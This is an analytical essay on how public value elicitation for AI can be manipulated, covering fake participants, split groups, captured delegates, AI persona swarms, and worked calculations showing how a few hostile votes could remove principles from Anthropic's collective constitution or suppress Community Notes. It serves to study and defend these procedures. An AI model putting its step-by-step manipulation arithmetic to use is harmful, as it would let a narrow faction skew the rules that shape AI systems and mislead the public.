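# Fake participants, manufactured groups and captured spokespeople in the elicitation of values for AI

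## How groups come to be counted, and three ways to exploit it

Value elicitation for AI means asking people, by vote, survey, comment or deliberation, how an AI system should behave, so that their answers can shape its rules or training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked about a thousand US adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a language model on the principles that scored best. Ordinary language model training also elicits values, though less visibly, when human annotators compare pairs of answers and developers fit a numerical score to their choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators really disagree, fitting such a score means deciding whose preferences prevail, which is what a voting rule does.

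Every procedure for eliciting values has a unit of representation, the thing that gets a weight, a seat or a veto. The simplest unit is one person. Many procedures also count groups, usually to protect minorities. This gives people a reason to invent participants, manufacture a group, or claim to speak for a group that never chose them.

### Seats, quotas and clusters

Declared groups exist, or say they exist, before the consultation starts, and the organisers name them and give each a seat or a weight. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want collective input at every stage of AI development, beginning with the decision whether to build a system. Since few members of the public are experts in machine learning, they suggest that advocacy organisations, civil society organisations or regulators could stand in for the public. They add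 that the weights of stakeholder groups may have to change between stages, and that a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, should set them.

Demographic categories work differently, because nobody speaks for them. The organisers set a quota for each category and recruit until they fill it. Which categories count can depend on the survey company's tools. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not match it by race because they relied on the company's tools for tracking demographics.

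Opinion groups do not exist until people vote. Polis is an online tool where participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, many of them written by other participants. Its software sorts people into clusters by the similarity of their votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, a page by the non-profit that develops Polis, identifies the method as k-means, an old and simple clustering algorithm that requires the number of clusters to be set in advance. Polis picks that number with the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer participants are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The developers concede that there is no single right way to find the groups in a conversation. A different algorithm could draw different groups from the same votes, and so protect different people.

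Counting by group is meant to protect minorities. If 80 percent of the participants belong to one camp, a plain count lets that camp win every statement, however strongly the other 20 percent object. Polis counters this "tyranny of the majority" with a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. Even a single small group united in opposition can therefore keep a statement from scoring high, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. In another online tool's instructions for participants, *Groups and consensus* states that groups get equal weight regardless of their size.

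### What a split gains

When every group gets equal weight, a group can increase its share by splitting. Suppose 300 people form three groups of 100, called A, B and C, and each group has one third of the total weight. If A splits into two groups of 50, there are four groups with a quarter of the weight each, so A's members now hold half the total. B and C have each dropped from a third to a quarter, although no one has joined A or changed their opinion. If A splits into m groups, its members hold m/(m + 2) of the weight, which is three fifths for a split into three.

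Under one person, one vote, splitting the group achieves nothing, since two groups of 50 still have 100 votes out of 300. But fake people work very well there, because 100 invented supporters bring A's side to 200 votes out of 400.

| Share held by A's side | At the start | After A splits in two | After 100 fake people join A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per group | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| One person, one vote | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

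The number of fakes needed in the bottom-right cell grows with the electorate. With three million real voters, A's side would need a million fakes to go from a third to a half. The gain from splitting does not depend on the number of people. The top-right cell understates the risk from fake people under group weights, because they can still fill a new group or outvote the real members of an existing one.

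If a group's weight depends only on its size, no set of weights can protect small groups without also rewarding groups that split. To favour small groups, the organisers have to give them more weight per head, so a group of 100 must get less than twice the weight of a group of 50. The group of 100 can then gain weight by splitting into two groups of 50.

How easily a group can split depends on what kind of group it is. A declared group can split with a new name and a letterhead, unless the organisers decide who qualifies as a group, which gives them a good deal of power. Nobody can split the category "over 65", though people can lie about their age. To split on Polis, members of one camp would have to vote differently enough on some statements for the software to separate them, while still voting together on the statement they care about.

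Options can multiply in the same way as groups. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions (unlimited comparisons, and a score free to take any value for each answer), the standard method of training on annotators' choices ranks answers by their Borda score. This is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer X to answer Y, so X leads 60 percent to 40. Now add a clumsy paraphrase of Y, which all 100 annotators rank directly below Y. X still beats each rival 60 percent of the time. Y beats X 40 percent of the time and its paraphrase 100 percent of the time, so its average rises to 70 percent and it overtakes X, although no annotator has changed their mind. Voting theorists call resistance to this effect clone robustness. Huang and colleagues had the same worry about their chatbot's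 principles, so they merged near-identical statements by hand to prevent any idea from gaining weight through repetition.

### Invented people, staged groups, captured groups

When a group of real people splits openly, it deceives nobody. Three other ways of gaining influence involve deception or a takeover, and commentators often confuse them with one another.

In a Sybil attack, one actor takes part under many identities that the organisers count as separate people. The standard statement of the problem is Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which proves a short series of results about peer-to-peer computer networks. The paper distinguishes the entity, which is the actual machine, from the identity, which is the label under which it appears. A participant who cannot inspect the others directly sees only their identities. Without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to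 a different entity, an attacker can always present more than one identity, except under conditions that no large system meets in practice.

Douceur's proof covers two alternatives to an authority. One is to set each identity a task, such as a computational puzzle. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then maintain ten identities. If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker does not need the extra resources, because one machine can solve the puzzle for each identity in turn. The other alternative is to let accepted members vouch for newcomers. If q members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, q colluding attackers can admit any number of additional fake identities.

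These theorems are about computers and do not apply exactly to people, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. If a consultation asks each participant for ten minutes of effort and people sign up over days or weeks, one patient person can complete the task many times. The remaining defence is to rely on an authority to distinguish one participant from another, though this reliance may go unacknowledged. Some of the systems that Douceur discusses identified machines by their network addresses, so they relied on the body that allocates addresses. Organisers who accept one answer per telephone number rely on telephone companies in the same way. Proof-of-personhood schemes, which let people show that they are distinct human beings, try to supply such an authority, ideally without revealing anyone's name.

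Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, gives a sense of how many identities can be fabricated when nobody checks. The agents are programs built on language models that act for an owner. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats the site as early evidence of fabricated identities, because researchers could trace its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 each. These figures come from *Hacking Moltbook*, in which the security company Wiz describes finding the site's database open to anyone. Registration had no rate limit, so a simple script could have added millions more agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) notes that one human account could run hundreds of agents at once and that the site could not detect this.

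The ratio dates from the turn of January and February. Within a week, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1.6 million agents, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a later version of the homepage that claimed over 2.8 million. The 17,000 are accounts, and nobody verified that each belonged to a different person, so there may have been even fewer humans. Moltbook is not a clear case of fraud, because the site let owners run many agents. It becomes a Sybil problem when somebody treats the number of agents as the number of independent voices.

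Deliberate manipulation can be very cheap too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined registries built on ERC-8004, a protocol for listing and rating AI agents on blockchains, and found widespread Sybil-style manipulation of reputations on all three blockchains it covered. A single feedback record was enough to fabricate an agent's reputation, and it cost $0.0027 on the cheapest blockchain and $0.055 on Ethereum.

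Astroturfing is an organised campaign presented as the spontaneous view of ordinary people. Its participants may be invented, which makes it a Sybil attack as well, or they may all be real. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) sort online campaigns by whether the identities are genuine and whether the words are. Bot networks fake both. Troll farms employ people to write posts themselves under false identities. In what Kunst and colleagues call cyborg propaganda, verified people post messages that a language model has written for them. An organiser issues one instruction, and the model combines it with each user's posting history and background to produce thousands of differently worded posts, each roughly in the user's own voice.

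Older campaigns were often detectable because they repeated the same sentences, and this method removes that clue. An identity check would not help either, because it would correctly pass all of these participants. The deception is about where their opinions came from and whether they are independent. Kunst and colleagues take some of their description from marketing material, which they treat as evidence of what vendors claim to offer. They also cite investigative reporting that one such platform, LogiVote, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Those clients work in electoral politics, so the method's use in a consultation about AI is still an inference.

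The two abuses merge when the personas are software. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe how one operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory and tone, that pursue a common goal across several communities. They stress that a crowd's judgement is informative only to the extent that its members judge independently. This matters a great deal for value elicitation because organisers treat agreement among strangers, especially those from different groups, as a reason to write something into a model's rules.

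Capture, which doesn't require fake participants, occurs when a narrow interest gains lasting control of a procedure, or of a group's voice in it, at the expense of the people the procedure or seat is meant to serve. For example, organisers may reserve a seat for disabled users and fill it with an established charity that has real members. If the charity's largest donor sells AI systems and comes to decide what its delegate may say, the delegate will serve the donor's interests, and a check on identities or membership would find nothing wrong. Bachmann and colleagues argue for intermediaries on the grounds that they have technical expertise the public lacks. This also suggests why capture is hard to notice, because members who cannot follow the technical discussion will struggle to tell when their delegate has stopped representing them. Constituencies that have never organised, such as children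 and casual users, are even worse off because they have no members' meeting at which anyone could object.

Reid and colleagues use the related term "substrate capture" for AI agents that gain disproportionate influence over the infrastructure they share and use that influence to entrench their advantage. Their subject is different, but persistence is essential in both uses. A delegate is captured if a lobbyist can count on them year after year, not if they lose a single argument to the lobbyist.

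### Organising openly

Coordination alone is not evidence of any of these abuses. A trade union that urges its members to answer a consultation, and sends them a model answer, is participating normally. Kunst and colleagues compare this kind of coordination to supporters holding up identical signs at a rally, where every onlooker can see that somebody organised it. In 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher of Meta defined "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" as people or pages working together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. Only the deception makes this behaviour wrong. In practice Meta has since narrowed its attention to "adversarial threat actors", which, as Kunst and colleagues observe, leaves a broad range of coordinated activity outside enforcement.

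There is a case for tolerance even when software does much of the writing. Kunst and colleagues take seriously the view that such tools let citizens pool their influence in a medium that already favours political and economic elites. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools might help people who lack time or fluency in the language to take part, provided the use is clearly disclosed and nobody is impersonated. They also warn that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts that are hard to tell from a malicious campaign, and that false accusations of being a bot can be used to discredit people. A filter that rejects similar answers would discard the union members' answers along with the astroturfers', but would miss a careful astroturfer who used a language model.

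Disclosure is therefore a better test than similarity. The test is whether there are as many participants as there appear to be, and whether they are open about who directs and pays for the campaign. The same test applies when groups split. Deaf users may have excellent reasons to leave a general disability organisation and form their own, and if every group has equal weight, they gain influence whatever their reasons. Other participants who find that unfair have a complaint against the counting rule, not the founders, unless the two organisations hide that they share members, money or leadership.

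## A chatbot constitution written by 1,002 Americans: what a small block of votes could do

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI, asked a sample of Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's employees had compiled Claude's existing constitution, the list of written principles that guided its training. Huang and colleagues wanted to see what list the public would write and how a model trained on it would behave. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents written principles as a way to steer a model's behaviour directly. That also makes such a consultation worth attacking, because anyone who can get a principle onto the list, or keep one off it, changes what the model learns.

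The organisers considered recruiting through social media advertisements, op-eds, their own networks, or a chain of referrals starting from groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. They chose a survey company, PureSpectrum, which supplied 1,002 US adults. They used two screening questions to admit only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In pilots without this filter, the organisers got more spam, and confused participants wrote off-topic statements.

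Participants voted on a modified version of Polis. They could add statements of their own, but only after voting on 30 existing ones, or on all of them if there were fewer. To give the first arrivals something to vote on, the organisers wrote 21 seed statements. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues put the average at 34 votes per person, though dividing the two totals gives 38. (Thirty-four happens to be the number of votes per submitted statement.)

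### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria that it and Anthropic had set beforehand. It removed about three quarters of them, leaving 275. The removed statements were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or badly phrased, or asked for something that no change to a constitution could bring about. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could, so "Never sexually harass" became a full sentence about what the AI should never do to users.

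Polis then sorted the participants into opinion groups. It starts from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty, because a person who votes 38 times has judged at most 14 percent of 275 statements. According to *The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. Principal components analysis then finds the two directions along which the rows differ most and places each participant on a flat map. K-means clustering puts a fixed number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its people, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

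This produced two groups. Huang and colleagues do not give the groups' sizes in the paper, but they published the anonymised votes and the code, so others can recompute them. How easily a few votes could have changed the outcome depends a good deal on these sizes.

The organisers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score selected was 0.723. The organisers had not chosen that cutoff in advance, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for a threshold. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96 with a median of 0.70, so the cutoff was near the middle of the ranking.

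Among the statements that failed for lack of agreement between the groups, one demanded that the AI put the common good above individual rights and another that it put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were seed statements, which the organisers had written to cover a range of views, so the groups' disagreement was partly over sentences that no participant had proposed.

Finally, three people independently merged similar statements, settled their differences by discussion, and reworded the results as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles and shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

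In training, a grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. The chatbot learns from these choices which kinds of answer to give. Anthropic trained two small models this way, differing only in their constitutions. They did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Huang and colleagues think the accessibility principle may explain the comparatively large improvement on disability.

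A single principle could also change a model's answer. The public constitution included "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined and the other model told one. The researchers had written some of their prompts to bring out such differences, so this example doesn't show how often this happens.

The two models were for research, and when the results appeared Claude still used the constitution that Anthropic's employees had curated. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* describes three funded projects that were also designed to find policies with strong support across polarised groups. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules mathematically, have since criticised the score that Polis uses and proposed replacements.

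### How a few votes can hold a statement down

For a statement s and opinion groups numbered 1 to G, group-aware consensus is

GAC(s) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_G

where p_g is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with the statement:

p_g = (agrees in group g + 1) / (votes in group g + 2)

The added 1 and 2 are a form of smoothing. The Computational Democracy Project says it uses them so that a group that has not voted on a statement gets a neutral estimate of one half, and so that the software never divides by zero. A "pass" counts as a vote but not as an agreement, so under this definition it lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does.

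Suppose, ignoring the smoothing, that 80 percent of participants are in one group and 20 percent in another. Everyone in the large group approves of statement X, but only a fifth of the small group does. Three quarters of each group approve of statement Y. X wins on plain approval, 84 percent to 75, but Y wins on group-aware consensus, 0.56 to 0.20. This is how the rule is meant to protect a small, united group from a majority.

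Some evidence suggests the problem is real. Collective Dialogues, one of the teams OpenAI funded, found a small group in every session who felt strongly that an AI assistant should never refuse certain questions. Majority voting produced outcomes this group strongly disagreed with.

If a hostile block of k people joins a group that has cast n votes on a statement, and nobody in the block agrees with the statement, the group's approval is multiplied by n/(n + k). The whole score is multiplied by the same factor, because it is a product. To bring a score S below a cut-off T, the block therefore needs more than n × (S/T − 1) votes. That number depends on how many votes the one group has cast, not on how many people voted in the other groups.

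### A hypothetical block of nine

The 275 statements that survived moderation received at most about 139 votes each on average, since some of the 38,252 votes will have gone to statements that the moderators later removed. A hypothetical statement with 140 votes, 70 from each of two groups, and 90 percent approval in both would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 without smoothing, well above 0.723.

Now nine accounts vote "disagree" and Polis places them all in the same group. Approval in that group falls from 63 out of 70 to 63 out of 79, or about 80 percent. The statement's score falls to 0.718, so it drops out of the constitution. With smoothing, the statement starts lower, at 0.790, so seven hostile votes are enough to remove it.

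Plain approval, meanwhile, has fallen only from 90 percent to about 85, but whether that drops the statement depends on the cut-off. When two groups approve equally, a score of 0.723 corresponds to 85 percent approval in each. A plain count with a cut-off of 85 percent would therefore also have dropped the statement after nine hostile votes. With two equal groups and a block hidden inside one of them, the group rule gives the attacker almost no advantage over a plain count.

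This changes when the groups are unequal. The table shows how many hostile votes would push the statement below the line, keeping the 140 votes and the 90 percent approval on each side.

| Where the hostile votes land | Needed without smoothing | Needed with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| One of two groups with 70 votes each | 9 | 7 |
| The larger group, when votes divide 100 to 40 | 13 | 9 |
| The smaller group, when votes divide 100 to 40 | 5 | 4 |
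| The larger group, when votes divide 120 to 20 | 15 | 9 |
| The smaller group, when votes divide 120 to 20 | 3 | 2 |
| No groups: plain approval with a line at 85 percent | 9 | 8 |

A block of voters could get itself counted among a small minority by copying that minority's answers on the statements that separate the groups. It would then need only about a third as many votes as a plain count would require, or fewer, so the people the rule is meant to protect are the easiest to outvote.

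The block would gain most if Polis treated it as a separate group. If all nine accounts rejected the statement, the group's smoothed approval would be 1/11 and the statement's score would fall to about 0.07. But nine accounts among a thousand would barely move the axes of the map, and k-means might well assign them to the nearest large group. Polis also chooses the number of groups by measuring how cleanly they separate, so the nine would have to stand well apart from everyone else. Huang and colleagues did not test whether a block this small could form its own group.

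A third group would also lower the other scores, because each would be multiplied by another number below one. Even a statement that all nine accounts supported would fall from 0.790 to 0.718. The organisers took a fixed number of ideas from the top of the ranking, so the cut-off would have fallen too. The nine would have had something close to a veto over any statement they singled out, though they could not have emptied the constitution.

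The example also assumes that the block can choose which statements it votes on. An average participant voted on at most one kept statement in seven, and Polis chose which ones to show. If fake accounts behaved like average participants, it would take about 65 of them to cast nine votes on a particular statement. Nine accounts could do the same if they kept voting until the statement came up, and they could also vote against others in the same session.

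Adding a statement to the constitution takes many more votes than removing one. A statement approved by 63 of 70 participants in one group and 52 of 70 in the other has a smoothed score of 0.654, as far below the 0.723 threshold as the first statement was above it. Raising it past the threshold takes 30 extra "agree" votes, all in the less enthusiastic group, while removing the first statement takes seven "disagree" votes. This imbalance comes mostly from the high threshold, not the groups, since a plain count with a threshold of 85 percent would produce a similar one.

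Near the cutoff, a single vote can sometimes decide whether a statement is included. A statement with 60 agreements out of 70 in one group and 61 out of 70 in the other scores 0.730 with smoothing, and one more "disagree" in the first group lowers that to 0.720. An honest participant who happened to see the statement and disagreed would have had the same effect, so chance already partly determined which statements near the cutoff entered the public constitution.

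### What protected the actual run

Huang and colleagues report no attack. This is weak evidence that none took place, because seven coordinated objectors can cast the same votes as seven sincere ones. But the design made an attack difficult, and attackers had little to gain because they could influence only a research model.

The closed panel was the main protection against fake participants. Because people could not register directly on the website, an attacker who wanted nine accounts had to get nine identities into PureSpectrum's pool, through the screening questions and into this particular study. Paid panels do admit fake respondents, so the protection was incomplete. If the organisers had advertised on social media, as they considered doing, they would have needed another way to tell participants apart.

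The 30-vote minimum applied only to people who wanted to submit a statement, and it helped to reduce duplicates and nonsense. It would not stop a block that only wanted to vote statements down. Moderation would not stop such a block either, because it could remove bad statements but not "disagree" votes. The organisers also removed invalid participants before the analysis, and they published the data from before and after this step, so outsiders can examine what it changed.

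Moderation also gave the Collective Intelligence Project far more influence over the final list than any nine voters could have had, because it deleted 852 statements and reworded others. There is no sign that it abused this position, and it published its criteria with examples of its harder decisions. But in a consultation with commercial or political stakes, someone who wanted a statement removed might find it easier to influence the moderator than to invent participants.

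The organisers guarded against repetition by merging duplicate statements, though they debated this because keeping the duplicates would in some sense have reflected majority opinion better. But repetition also made some ideas harder to vote down. The organisers combined four statements about being unbiased or objective into one principle. A hostile block that voted down one of the four would have achieved little, because the other three would still have put the idea in the constitution. The principle on accessibility for disabled people came from three statements, and the one on admitting to flaws came from only one. Unusual ideas, including those that matter mainly to a minority, were therefore the most vulnerable to such a block.

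*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes a way to do something like the merging automatically when developers train a model on annotators' choices between answers. It counters the effect that paraphrased answers have on the standard training method by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others and more to answers that differ from the rest. In a small experiment where language models acted as annotators and judged answers to a single prompt, near-copies affected the new method's results much less than the standard method's.

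Procaccia and colleagues suggest that this weighting would also help against deliberate manipulation. It should help if the manipulation consists of adding answers, but it would do nothing about added annotators. Their guarantee assumes that the collected comparisons reflect the population's true preferences, and fake people break that assumption. Nine invented annotators who all prefer the same answer change the win rates themselves, and the weighting cannot discount them.

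### Scoring the same votes by other rules

Remesh, another online platform, also scores statements by group, but its organisers usually define the groups in advance, as they might with Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. A statement's score is its approval rate in the group that likes it least. If two groups each cast 70 votes on a statement, with 90 percent approval in both, nine additional hostile votes in one group would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.80. If that group had originally cast only 20 votes, the same nine would lower the score to 0.62.

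If the groups are set in advance, the block cannot become a third group by voting strangely. But a person may be able to join a group just by claiming to belong to it, so the protection this gives depends on how the organisers check such claims. They have most reason to check carefully in the smallest group. Fixed groups also give no protection to a minority that the organisers didn't think of.

The two rules also treat honest voters differently. Blair and colleagues imagine 70 people in one group and 30 in another, with 60 supporters to divide between them. Remesh's score is highest when 60 percent of each group approves, which means 42 supporters from the large group and 18 from the small one. The Polis score is highest with 30 from each, which is everyone in the small group but less than half of the large one. An additional supporter from the small group can therefore raise the score more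 than one from the large group, which gives an attacker a reason to pose as a member of the small group.

The proportional veto core, an older idea from voting theory, doesn't require dividing participants into groups. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, by Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, applies it to software that drafts many possible statements and has to choose one that everyone can live with. A coalition of 30 percent of participants can block a statement if all its members prefer the same 70 percent or more of the alternatives to it. For a coalition of 10 percent, that share rises to at least 90 percent. Any set of people can act as a coalition, so no clustering is necessary, and a faction gains nothing by presenting itself as two.

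Fake participants still gain influence under this rule, but in proportion to their number. If nine had joined the 1,002 participants and everyone had ranked all 275 statements, the nine could have blocked any two statements without support from anyone else. Blocking 60 would have taken about 280 fake accounts. On Polis, by contrast, nine accounts can vote against any number of statements.

The veto core would not fit easily into the 2023 procedure because it needs rankings instead of "agree" and "disagree" votes and is designed to find one acceptable statement, not a list of 75. Blair and colleagues started from a version for approval votes but found it unsuited to online deliberation. That version gives more power to people who approve of more alternatives, but if every statement is paired with its opposite, all consistent voters approve of the same number.

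Whoever supplies the alternatives also gains power. To block a statement, a coalition has to prefer a certain share of the alternatives to it, so flooding the pool with statements that its members like makes it easier for them to block the rest. Chooi and colleagues accept that people must regard the source of alternatives as fair, and suggest that a language model might serve as that source. They also show that ignoring duplicates can do harm. For example, the software might draft 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, a voting rule that ignores duplicates must choose it. Under the proportional veto core, even a small minority could block it.

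Blair and colleagues keep the idea of bridging but object to relying on one division of the participants. They point out that every statement already divides people into those who approve of it and those who don't. They score a statement on each of the divisions that the other statements create, then average the results. They propose two families of measures. The first, in the version they test, uses the lower of the two approval rates in each division, as Remesh does. The second, pairwise disagreement, is based on how often a statement's supporters disagree with each other about the other statements.

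They tested these measures on approval votes from two French presidential elections. In 2007, 47 percent of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, the highest rate among the leading candidates on their measures. Both new measures ranked him first, while the Polis method ranked him eleventh out of twelve because of the particular groups it had drawn. When the researchers hid part of the data, the new measures also stayed much closer to their original rankings than the Polis method did. With few votes visible, and statements shown the way Polis shows them, the Polis rankings ran opposite to the true ones.

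These results bear on the public constitution because its table of votes was at most 14 percent full, close to the median of 15.5 percent for the Polis conversations in a public archive. The French test was harsher, though. The elections had only 16 and 12 candidates, so when the table was about that full, a voter had judged two or three of them, whereas an average participant in 2023 judged about 38 statements. The Polis procedure, as Blair and colleagues describe it, discards voters with fewer than seven responses, so it would have discarded nearly all of these French voters. Unstable groups may have affected the public constitution, but the elections cannot show how badly.

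Hostile votes are also a different problem from missing ones, and Blair and colleagues did not test their measures against attackers. They note that the measures do not distinguish strategic voting from real disagreement. The formulas imply that, under the measure that takes the lower of the two sides' approval rates, a block can choose its side of each division by how it votes on the dividing statement, and can join the smaller side when that suits it. If 120 people approve of the dividing statement and 20 don't, and 18 of those 20 approve of the target statement, nine accounts that reject both statements would cut the target's approval on the smaller side from 18 out of 20 to 18 out of 29. The damage to the target's average across divisions depends on how many of them are this lopsided.

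Pairwise disagreement is harder to exploit in this way. When everyone votes on everything, a statement's score is the total disagreement among all pairs of its supporters, divided by the square of the number of participants. An account that rejects the statement adds nothing to that total but increases the number of participants, which lowers every statement's score in the same proportion. So to push one statement down the ranking, the block would have to raise its rivals. A fake supporter adds most to a statement's score by disagreeing with its real supporters on everything else.

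## Community Notes: counterfeiting agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), uses a bridging rule that researchers have tested against cheating far more thoroughly than the others. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context to it, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to the public only if enough raters with different points of view find it helpful.

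The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. X publishes the scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the whole procedure. By June 2025 the published data contained about 133 million ratings from 1.15 million people. Meta, TikTok and Google have since adopted similar systems.

People also have a strong incentive to cheat. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which attaching a note to a post within 12 hours cut reposts by about half. Anyone who makes a living from attention, or wants a false story to spread, gains by keeping notes off their own posts and getting them onto their opponents'.

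### How the model explains a rating

The software turns the three possible ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0. It then looks for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings through one equation, which Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, write as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average across the whole system, i_u is the leniency of rater u, and i_n is the note's general helpfulness. Leniency is included because some people call nearly everything helpful. The last term measures the match between the rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's, f_n. Both viewpoints are positions on a single scale with zero in the middle, so their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software derives this scale from which raters agree with each other. The scale has no preset meaning,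 but it usually corresponds to political orientation.

X normally shows a note only when its general helpfulness, i_n, is above 0.40. The note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose a note has received 70 ratings, all "helpful" and all from one political camp. The note may be good, or it may only appeal to that camp's views, and the ratings fit either explanation. The software penalizes large estimates of general helpfulness about five times as heavily as large estimates of viewpoint, so it attributes more than half of the note's support to the match in viewpoints. If people from the other camp also rate the note "helpful", a match in viewpoints cannot explain both sets of ratings, so the software attributes the support to general helpfulness.

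The table applies the equation to a simplified case in which the two camps are at −0.5 and 0.5, every rater has typical leniency, and the raters' own numbers stay fixed. The note has 70 ratings, close to X's average.

| Ratings on the note | Share "helpful" | General helpfulness | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 from camp A, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.28 | No |
| 49 from camp A "helpful", 21 from camp B "not helpful" | 70% | 0.16 | No |
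| 67 from camp A and 3 from camp B, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 35 from each camp, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.57 | Yes |

Even a million ratings from camp A, all favorable, would leave the first note's score at about 0.29, which is too low to pass. Three favorable ratings from camp B are enough, provided nobody else in that camp objects. The rule is very hard to beat by adding raters from one camp, but it gives great weight to a few people who seem to come from the other.

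### Voting notes down

Some people have tried the simplest form of cheating, organising "not helpful" ratings. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), a report by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra with more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025 the channel asked subscribers to rate down a note on one of its own X posts, which claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used methamphetamine. The note had reached "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed. About a day later it lost that status and disappeared from public view. Published notes attract new ratings anyway, so the appeal may not have been the cause. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from Shadow of Ezra and a second channel.

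The damage such campaigns do is hard to measure with real data, because nobody knows which raters are honest or which notes deserve publication. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, therefore used simulated data. They assigned each note a true helpfulness and slant, and each rater a true leniency and slant, then generated ratings from these values and ran X's published code on the ratings. A typical dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X.

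Truong and colleagues tested two kinds of bad rater. Indiscriminate bad raters behave honestly until they see a note good enough to publish, and then rate it down. They don't coordinate. When they made up about 12 percent of all raters and did this every time, the system published only unhelpful notes.

Coordinated bad raters rate down only the good notes that lean to one side, as a political faction might. When they made up roughly 20 percent of all raters, they suppressed every targeted note that deserved publication and did not affect notes on the other side. The damage began at about 5 percent. Fewer bad raters were needed if the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. Depending on the mix of raters, between 5 and 19 percent was enough to suppress nine tenths of the targeted notes.

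Attackers on X might need far fewer than 230,000 people, which is roughly 20 percent of its raters. The simulation assigned notes to raters at random, whereas raters on X can choose which notes to rate. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, so a 20 percent share is about 18 hostile ratings per note, which a few dozen people who agreed on their targets could supply. This conversion is rough, because some of the damage in the simulation may have come from bad raters distorting the estimates for everyone else.

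An operator could notice an attack on this scale, because the share of targeted notes that were published fell from around 20 percent to around 1 percent. To see that drop, the operator would first have to sort the notes by slant, but the software's estimates of slant became less accurate as the attack grew. Honest disagreement also makes some of the loss harder to detect, because even with no bad raters and no polarisation, the system failed to publish 30 to 40 percent of the helpful notes.

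### Earning the right to count

X's first defence against bad raters is to keep a record of how each rater has performed. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an older version of the programme's documentation, gives the formula

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of a person's ratings that qualify for the calculation and s is how many of those matched the note's final status. The term h counts the notes that the person called helpful but that other raters found extremely abusive. The score must be at least 0.66. A rater with 30 qualifying ratings and 20 matches just passes, at 0.67, but a single endorsement of an abusive note would bring the same rater down to 0.33.

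A rating goes into a rater's record only if it was made in the note's first 48 hours and before the rater could have known the outcome. Otherwise anyone could build a good record by copying settled results. Raters must have at least ten ratings before their ratings can count. The software scores all the notes once, drops raters who fall short, and scores the notes again.

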